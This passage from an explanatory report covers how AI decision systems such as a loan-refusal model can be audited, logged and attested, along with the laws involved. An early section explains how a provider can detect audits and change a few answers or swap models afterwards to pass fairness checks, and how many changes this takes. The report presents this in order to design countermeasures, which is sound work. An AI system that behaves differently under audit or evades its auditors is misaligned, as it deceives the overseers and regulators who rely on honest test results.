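Developers object to deeper access mainly because it risks leaks. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. The interface is the least developed of these ideas,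 because some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Cen and Alur also claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is true only if the system responds to the auditor as it does to everyone else. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 emissions scandal, in which Volkswagen was found to have programmed its software to behave differently during inspections.

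Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a more recent case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a searchable archive of advertisements, to look for scams. Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then gave a false impression of how well Meta was controlling scams.

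A company that recognises an audit needs to change very few answers. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of that group. To bring a gap *d* within a permitted limit *ε*, the company must therefore change at least

(*d* − *ε*) × *n*_min

answers, where *n*_min is the size of the smaller group. In the audit above, with 1,370 cases per group, a gap of five points and a limit of two, this is 0.03 × 1,370, or 42 answers out of 2,740. In Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues' own example, the company hides an excess of one point in a balanced audit of 400 cases by changing two answers.

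Detecting such changes is a separate task from measuring fairness, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) explains, since a company can be fair and still dishonest with its auditor. One approach is to plant cases whose genuine answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from having submitted them earlier through an ordinary account. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the *k* planted cases, the chance of catching it is about

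1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

If a company changed 42 of 2,740 answers, an auditor who planted 50 test cases would have about a 54% chance of catching it. The test cases are useless if the company can recognise them.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger list. The company and the auditor agree on, for example, 20,000 applications, and the company decides all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random 2,740 using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entries are fetched. Because the company does not know which answers the auditor will read, it has to narrow the gap across the whole list, with a margin for bad luck in the sampling. If it removed the whole five-point gap to be as safe as possible, it would change 500 of the 20,000 answers, or 2.5% instead of 1.5%.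 Fifty planted cases would then catch it about 72% of the time.

In tests on three datasets, hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. Hiding the audit helped little when one group was very small. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 planted cases. The main theorem gives a number of changes that would be enough for the company to pass, but does not show that fewer would fail, so the method's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it may appear.

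A company can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) allows it to switch to any model that gives the same answers on the audited cases, since the auditor could repeat those cases to check. The paper calls an audit *ε*-manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap stays within *ε* of the truth for every such model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing test cases can beat random sampling, because the answer to one case then reveals nothing about the answer to any other.

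Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage the company could do. Take 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, with 700 approvals in the first and 650 in the second. A company that wanted the widest possible gap would approve the 300 it had refused in the first group and refuse the 650 it had approved in the second, a total of *N* = 950 changes. An auditor who checks *B* cases can block at most *B* of these changes, so the company can still widen the gap by at least

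(*N* − *B*) / *s*_max

where *s*_max is the size of the larger group. If the auditor checks 500 cases and chooses all of them from the 950, the gap can still grow by 45 points, from 5 to 50. If the auditor picks the 500 at random from the 2,000 applicants, only about 240 will be among the 950, and the gap can grow by about 71 points.

This is a worst case that assumes a company that wants to be as unfair as possible and a model that can memorise any set of exceptions. When Verma and colleagues tried the switch with ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the gap grew by less. Few lenders have a reason to maximise unfairness, but one might drop a costly correction once the auditor has left.

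If the company cannot tell test cases from ordinary ones, the earlier calculations still hold for the period of the test, and repeating the test unannounced limits how long a later change can go unnoticed. Cryptographic proofs could prevent the company from switching models by tying each reply to the audited model. An auditor can also sample decisions the company has already issued to real people. The company can no longer change how it treated them, although it could still doctor the records.

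### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 5, 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Cen and Alur report that the data must normally come from the tool's past use. Auditors may use test data if there is too little history, but they may not infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so candidates who did not state them are left out of that part of the analysis. The rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

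For tools that score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, but men take all of the top 20 places, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will see no women. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also raises concerns about the reliability of the data and about which demographic groups the audits include. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an audit firm that built software for complying with the law.

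*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing research by Groves and colleagues, reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. This count does not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer can fall outside the law if it gives the tool's output no more weight than other criteria and does not let the output overrule human judgement.

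In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These figures concern compliance with the law, not how many of the tools discriminated.

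Even with perfect compliance, a rejected candidate would learn only the rates for groups. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind automated claims, argues that to contest a decision, a person needs to know what the system claimed about them and which source it relied on.

### Illinois's audits of AI developers

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that this covers only a handful of companies.

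Each company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. Before the bill passed, the industry coalition TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

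A provider could pass this audit while its model refused loans unfairly, because the audit does not examine decisions about individuals. Other state laws address such decisions more directly. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, placed duties on the developers and deployers of systems used for consequential decisions, including those about credit. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notifying people about its use, according to National Law Review (2026). Under Senate Bill 315, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, and an amendment states that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue.

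## Logs, and the legal right to see them

A reviewer examining one refusal needs records made at the time of the decision, because a later test can't recover what the model received or returned. The reviewer also needs the power to obtain those records and a way to tell whether anyone has altered them.

### What a log has to contain

Reconstructing the loan decision requires nine items. The table below compares them with the log entries of Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that lets businesses use hosted models. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes these log entries.

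| Item | What it could reveal | In a Bedrock log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the model received an income of 4,200 or 2,400 | Yes, in the request |
| Hidden instructions | Which lending policy the model had to apply | The bank's own, in the request; no field for additions by the provider |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the credit record belonged to someone else | The text, if the bank's software put it in the request; no field for where it came from |
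| Model version | Which model the provider claims to have run | A model ID or a profile ID |
| Settings | How much randomness the bank allowed | Those the bank sent |
| Random seed | The starting number for the random choice of words | No field |
| Output | What the model recommended | Yes |
| Human action | Whether the loan officer reviewed the file | No field |
| Time | The order of events | Yes |

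Bedrock keeps this log only if the customer turns it on. Even then, it covers only requests sent through one of the service's connection points. The customer also chooses which kinds of data to log, so a scanned payslip that the model read may be missing if the bank hasn't enabled image logging.

The bank itself has to record the loan officer's part. Bedrock lets customers attach tags to a request, so the bank could tag each request with the application number and link the model's reply to the officer's notes. If the times show that the officer confirmed the refusal four seconds after the reply arrived, the human review was probably a formality, which can affect the applicant's legal rights.

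Without the seed, nobody can repeat the random draw. A reviewer with the rest of the log entry can still submit the same input many times and estimate how often the model recommends refusal, as long as the provider still offers that version of the model.

AWS delivers the entries to storage in the bank's own account. Unless the bank has locked that storage, its staff may be able to edit or delete the entries. The entry format has no signature or hash that would reveal an edit.

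### Making changes detectable

The simplest way to expose edits is a hash chain. The bank hashes each entry to get *a*ᵢ, then hashes the result together with the previous link:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ)

Each link depends on every entry before it, so if the bank changes the applicant's income in an old entry, that entry's hash changes and so does every later link. But the bank could recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the chain reveals the change only if an outsider already holds one of the later links. For example, the bank might send the latest link to a regulator every evening.

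Checking an old entry in a long chain is cumbersome because the checker needs the 32-byte hash of every later entry. For an early entry in a log of a million, those hashes total about 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller. The bank hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the first round produces *N*₁₂, *N*₃₄, *N*₅₆ and *N*₇₈, the second produces *N*₁₋₄ and *N*₅₋₈, and the third produces the root.

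Suppose the applicant's decision is entry 3 and a regulator holds the root. To show that her entry is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and three hashes: *a*₄, *N*₁₂ and *N*₅₋₈. The regulator hashes the entry to get *a*₃ and computes

*N*₃₄ = H(*a*₃, *a*₄)

*N*₁₋₄ = H(*N*₁₂, *N*₃₄)

root = H(*N*₁₋₄, *N*₅₋₈)

If the result matches the root the regulator already holds, the entry is the one the bank logged. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof reveals no other customer's file, provided the bank adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, as in a commitment.

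The regulator also needs to know that the bank only ever adds entries. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. The bank supplies *N*₁₋₄, *N*₅₆ and *N*₇₈, which together form a consistency proof. Hashing the first two gives Monday's root:

Monday's root = H(*N*₁₋₄, *N*₅₆)

Adding the third gives Tuesday's:

Tuesday's root = H(*N*₁₋₄, H(*N*₅₆, *N*₇₈))

If both match the roots the regulator received, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

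The bank could still keep two logs and show one root to the regulator and another to the applicant. Each log would pass every check on its own. Outside witnesses make this much harder. A witness, perhaps a university or a consumer group, remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. If the applicant and the regulator accept only roots that three of five named witnesses have signed, the bank would need at least one witness willing to sign both versions, because any two groups of three share a member. The witnesses see only hashes, not loan files.

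### How web certificates use the same design

Merkle tree logs already protect web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has required evidence that all newly issued public certificates have been logged.

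The operator of a certificate log responds to each submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. The browser checks for these promises before it trusts the site. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Both protections are harder to reproduce for loans. Certificates are public, so the victim of a false one can find it, but a bank can't publish its customers' applications. A website also stops working in Chrome if its certificate isn't logged, whereas a loan refusal takes effect whether or not it is logged. A lender has little reason to log an embarrassing decision unless a regulator or court penalises it for the omission.

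### False entries, missing entries and receipts

A Merkle tree protects an entry only after the bank has made it. If the bank writes a false entry, the tree preserves it. The bank can also make no entry, which leaves the applicant with nothing to check.

A signed receipt limits both. When the bank sends its decision, it could include the hash of the log entry, the time, a deadline for adding the entry to the log, and its signature over all three. If the deadline passes and the bank can't produce an inclusion proof for that hash, the applicant can use the receipt to show that the bank broke its promise to log the entry. If banks normally issue receipts, an applicant who doesn't get one knows at once that something is wrong.

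A receipt forces the bank to commit to an entry before it knows who will complain, though the entry could still be false. It can also let the applicant check the details she knows. The bank could hash each part of the entry separately, show her the part containing her application, and keep its lending policy hidden. If a clerk had typed 2,400 instead of 4,200, she could see the mistake on the day she got the letter. If the case reached court, the judge could order the bank to open the other parts, and the bank could not change them beforehand.

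The provider can also give the bank a receipt by signing the hashes of the request and the reply. The bank could not then alter its copy of either undetected without the provider's help. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, which sets internet standards, uses records that both parties sign. When an AI agent has no counterparty, it records its actions alone in a hash chain, and the latest link is periodically sent to an outside log or time-stamping service.

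Logs don't show which weights ran, as the consultancy noze points out in its blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Bedrock fills in the model ID itself, so the log records only which model the service claims to have run. Even an accurate entry can miss a fault. When some Claude requests were sent to the wrong servers in August 2025, a log would presumably still have given the right model name, because the correct model was running. Stronger evidence would require hardware that signs a record of the software it loaded, or a commitment to the model's internal values that someone could check by re-running part of the computation.

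### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require logs for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

In the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article lists what the records must include, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit decisions, so a bank could comply without recording all nine items in the table above.

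Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial regulation already requires. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. If an applicant waits seven months to complain, the provider or deployer may already have lawfully deleted its logs.

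The Act's "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds loan software around a general-purpose model is therefore probably both provider and deployer. The company that runs the model may have no duty under these articles to keep logs of the bank's requests.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. For systems in Annex III, which covers uses such as credit and employment, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

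Even after those dates, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities using such systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the bank introduces its loan software in 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to keep these logs. There will likely be disputes over whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

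### The right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles the applicant to obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about her (Article 15). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

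The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

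An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law by neither explaining the result nor giving sufficient reasons for withholding the explanation. CK tried to enforce the ruling, but the City of Vienna found that the agency had already told her enough. She appealed to a Vienna court, which noticed that the information the agency had given her indicated very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that led to the refusal.

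An expert appointed by that court proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this she was entitled to.

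The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complicated. Sending her a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

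For a language model, the bank could produce such an explanation by changing the applicant's income and running the model again, repeating each figure several times because the output varies randomly. The bank might find that the model usually recommends approval above 3,000 a month. But to describe the procedure *actually* applied, it needs to know which instructions, documents, settings and model version it used that day. Without a log, it may explain a different system from the one that refused her.

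The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Texas court in the Houston case, by contrast, had let SAS keep its secrets.

This gives the applicant an explanation but only limited means of checking it herself. The CJEU said that the general right of access lets people check the accuracy of their own data, and that other people's data and trade secrets go to the authority or the court. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the records, if reliable records exist.

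### What the refused applicant can demand

In the loan example, a human officer made the final decision, so the bank might argue that the processing was not "solely" automated. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, makes that argument harder to sustain. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The same reasoning may not extend to a recommendation produced by the bank's own software, but an officer who merely confirms every recommendation does little to make the decision less automated.

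Article 86 of the AI Act covers cases in which a human makes the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, it applies to decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR still overshadows it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively.

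It's unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide that predates the postponement, gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026. The 2026 regulation did not move that date, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The exemption for older systems might also apply.

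If the bank is subject to EU law, she has these options:

| What she can demand | From whom | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her data and the credit profile the system produced | The bank | GDPR Article 15 | The rights of others, including trade secrets |
| An explanation of how the system used her data | The bank, or a credit agency if its score was decisive | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The decision must count as automated |
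| A human review and a chance to contest the decision | The bank | GDPR Article 22(3) | The decision must count as automated, and other safeguards apply if a specific law authorised it |
| An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The bank | AI Act Article 86 | Uncertain effect before December 2027 |
| An independent examination of material the bank calls secret | The data protection authority or a court | GDPR Article 15, as the CJEU interpreted it | She may see only part of the material |

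She should ask for her data first, because that request doesn't depend on how much the loan officer contributed and could reveal the mistyped income. The bank normally has one month to answer.

None of these rights entitles her to the complete log, including the bank's instructions and the provider's server records. If the provider only processes data on the bank's behalf, she will generally have to go through the bank. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, however, a data protection authority can obtain personal data and any other information it needs from both companies. If she suspects discrimination, she can also approach an equality body. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets such bodies obtain documents through the authority that supervises AI systems, and that authority must request them from the provider or the deployer where necessary.

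### Portable records and TRACE

An authority that obtains logs from several companies may receive them in incompatible formats. Standards now being developed would define signed records that anyone can check, wherever the AI ran. Much of this work is still in Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which have no official standing.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a record format for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as databases and email. The format covers messages, tool use, the model's written reasoning and system events, which include much of what a reviewer of the loan decision would need. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another individual's draft, borrows from web certificates and accepts an inclusion proof from a public log as evidence that an agent is registered.

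The most prominent industry proposal is TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026. In August, OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to OPAQUE (2026), a TRACE record provides evidence of which software ran, which policies the system enforced, what class of data was involved and which tools an agent used. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says the system can prove what models and agents "actually did".

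The example in *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on the Python software site PyPI, is more limited. It has fields for the model's name and version, a hash of its weights, a measurement of the software environment, and hashes of the policy and the list of tool calls, and it links to a public Merkle tree registry. It has no field for the input, the output, the random seed or any human action. Such a record might help show that the bank's approved software was running, but a reviewer would still have to get the loan file and the model's reply elsewhere. To check the hash of the weights, the bank would need a reference value from the model's developer.

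The page calls version 0.1 a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many organisations use the records, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The makers' accounts of who is involved differ. OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation (2026) name Microsoft among the companies that developed TRACE, while TII (2026), an Abu Dhabi research institute and founding collaborator, lists Microsoft only as a supporter. OPAQUE originally announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

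TRACE differs from an ordinary signed log mainly in that the evidence about the software environment comes from a processor, and not just from the company operating it. If someone can make the processor sign a false measurement, the record will be wrong but still pass its checks.

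## Trusted hardware that reports what it is running

TRACE takes its evidence from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's operator. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the TEE has loaded. If the provider handled the bank's request inside a TEE, its staff should be unable to read the loan file or secretly change the program, and the bank could check the attestation remotely before sending anything.

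### From a key in the chip to a signed reply

During manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a private key that software cannot read, and certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The processor keeps the result in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the hash of the *i*th piece of software. This is a hash chain like the one for logs, and its final value is called the measurement. If the provider altered its program to keep a copy of every loan file, the measurement would change.

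The program in the TEE then generates a new key pair and requests a report from the processor. The report contains the measurement, the program's new public key and a random number that the bank has just sent. The processor signs the report with its built-in key, or with another key that the built-in one certifies. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.

The bank's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, looks for its random number and compares the measurement with the expected value. If all three checks pass, it encrypts the loan file so that only the measured program, which holds the matching private key, can read it. Without this encryption, the provider could show the bank a genuine report from one machine and send the file to another.

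After running the model, the program signs the reply. For use in a dispute, the signature should also cover the request and the weights:

signature = Sign(*k*, H(request), H(reply), H(weights))

where *k* is the program's private key. The bank can store the signature with the report, and a court could check both later without the provider's help. Unlike an ordinary signed receipt, this one comes from a program that the provider could not alter without changing the measurement.

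Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that combines attestation, a shared secret key and signed, encrypted messages on an H100 GPU. The developers released the prototype to measure delays, and they warn that nobody has audited the code.

### Graphics processors and models that need several chips

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection must cover them too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes two ways to do this. The GPU can have its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Alternatively, the system can let only the main processor's TEE reach an ordinary GPU, but data then passes between the two unencrypted, and according to the paper this approach is not completely secure.

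NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 GPUs have these protections built in. The bank checks one report for the main processor and another for the GPU, and the two chips encrypt the data they send each other. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases the keys for a session only after these checks succeed.

If a model is too big for one GPU, the provider splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results for every token. An operator who could read or alter that traffic would bypass the protection inside each chip, so every GPU needs its own attestation and every link needs encryption. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) still listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit of the technology. The B200 encrypts the links between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran models on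 eight of them in one machine. They did not measure models spread over several machines, which they describe as structurally harder to protect.

### What connects a measurement to a model

A matching measurement identifies the program that loaded, but not necessarily the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program is a loader that contains no weights and can run many models, so a provider could switch to a cheaper model without changing the measurement.

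The loader therefore has to hash the weights and either report the hash or refuse to run if the hash is wrong. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a service built this way. The measurement covers the core of the operating system and a small start-up program. That program checks the disk, and the inference program on the disk checks the weights. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open model, but if the model is secret, the customer can confirm only that its name always refers to the same weights. If the provider had also committed to the weights it sent for an independent audit, the customer could check that the service was running those weights.

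Someone also has to know what the measured program does. The provider can publish the source code or have an auditor inspect and vouch for it. The inspected code must match the program that runs. With a reproducible build, several parties compile the same source and confirm that they get identical programs. If only the provider builds it, the bank cannot rule out that the provider added a function that copies loan files.

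A genuine attestation can describe insecure software. The website *Is private inference real yet?* checks the attestations of several commercial services every day. In May 2026 it reported that one group of models on the service RedPill was running on a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in remotely. The measured start-up script installed the operator's login key. A customer who compared the measurement with the service's own expected value could have found that the two matched.

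The checking software can be faulty too. The website warned that a tool it relied on, made by the company Phala, read NVIDIA's and Intel's signed attestation results without verifying the signatures. The website's own passing marks therefore relied on unverified signatures.

Finally, the provider must publish the expected measurements somewhere it cannot change them for a single customer. Otherwise it could run a special program for the bank and give the bank a matching measurement. A public Merkle tree log with outside witnesses prevents this.

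Even with all these links in place, the bank has evidence only that a particular program ran, so a refusal based on a mistyped income would still pass every check. Bugs like those that degraded Claude in August 2025 could also occur inside a TEE, though a public log of measurements might help users see when the software changed.

### Which services offer confidentiality, and which offer integrity

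Confidentiality means the operator cannot read the prompt, and integrity here means the named model, unaltered, processed it. A TEE can supply both, but a service may offer only one. For example, a sealed program could keep the loan file secret while running a substitute model, or a provider could prove which model ran and still read every file.

Most large deployments aim mainly at confidentiality.

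| System | Who can use it | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | People using AI features on Apple devices | Yes, with public software for researchers to check | Users' devices check the software; Apple chooses the models |
| Google's Private AI Compute | People using certain Google AI features | Against individual insiders, but not Google as a whole | Google checks the software against its own values |
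| Anthropic's design with Pattern Labs | Nobody yet | For both prompts and weights | An optional check for the user |
| Smaller attested services | Businesses and developers | Varies | Varies, and customers may need their own checks |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for AI tasks too large for a phone. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in a public append-only log can read it. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. The servers have no remote login and delete the user's data after replying. They also protect model files against alteration, but Apple promises public measurements only for code, so outsiders can examine the software more easily than the weights.

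Deleting everything protects privacy but leaves Apple nothing to examine if a user disputes an answer. A bank using a service like this would have to keep its own copies and signed replies.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Its servers attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them, but they compare measurements with internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the server programs. As of November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, calls the assurances difficult to verify because the code is closed and there is no program to inspect.

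Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues' report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), explains that the user's device relies on a key held in one Google system. That system releases the decrypted data only to a server with a token from another Google system, which checks the hardware attestation. The reviewers concluded that users had strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization".

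Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out principles for a service but does not announce one. It covers keeping both the customer's data and the developer's weights secret, and describes customer verification of the program as beneficial but optional. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts, with about 70% confidence, that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

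Smaller companies already sell attested inference, mostly with open models. Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt for every reply. The customer can check the receipt against an attestation of the gateway, the server that receives requests and passes them on. This is close to what the bank needs, but the receipt is weak evidence if nobody has verified the machine to which the gateway passes requests. When the site *Is private inference real yet?* checked models in May 2026, its test of that machine failed for seven of them.

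The site also reports a case in which integrity checking worked. On May 5, 2026, a customer's software compared the model name in the attestation with the one it had requested and found that the service had switched from DeepSeek-V3.1 to Qwen3.5-122B without telling the customer. The site does not suggest that the switch was deliberate. The check needed only a single request, while statistical tests need tens or hundreds of replies.

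### How much TEEs slow a model down

A GPU in a TEE calculates at almost full speed. The delay comes mainly from encrypting the commands and data that pass between chips. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to a B200 took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, the protected GPU took 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one. When they bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer.

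The slowdown is therefore usually smaller when each command gives the GPU more work. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput losses of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank as inputs grew longer and the GPU handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200.

| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, one request at a time | 15.4% lower throughput |
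| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% lower throughput |
| Hazy Research | H100 | Qwen-32B, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more delay |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), mostly generating text | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8% and 3.6% lower throughput in two sets of runs |
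| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 35–39% lower throughput |

Providers serve many customers at once, so the second row reflects their overhead better than the first. For a single user, Cai and colleagues found that the first token arrived after 71 milliseconds instead of 65, a difference a loan officer would not notice.

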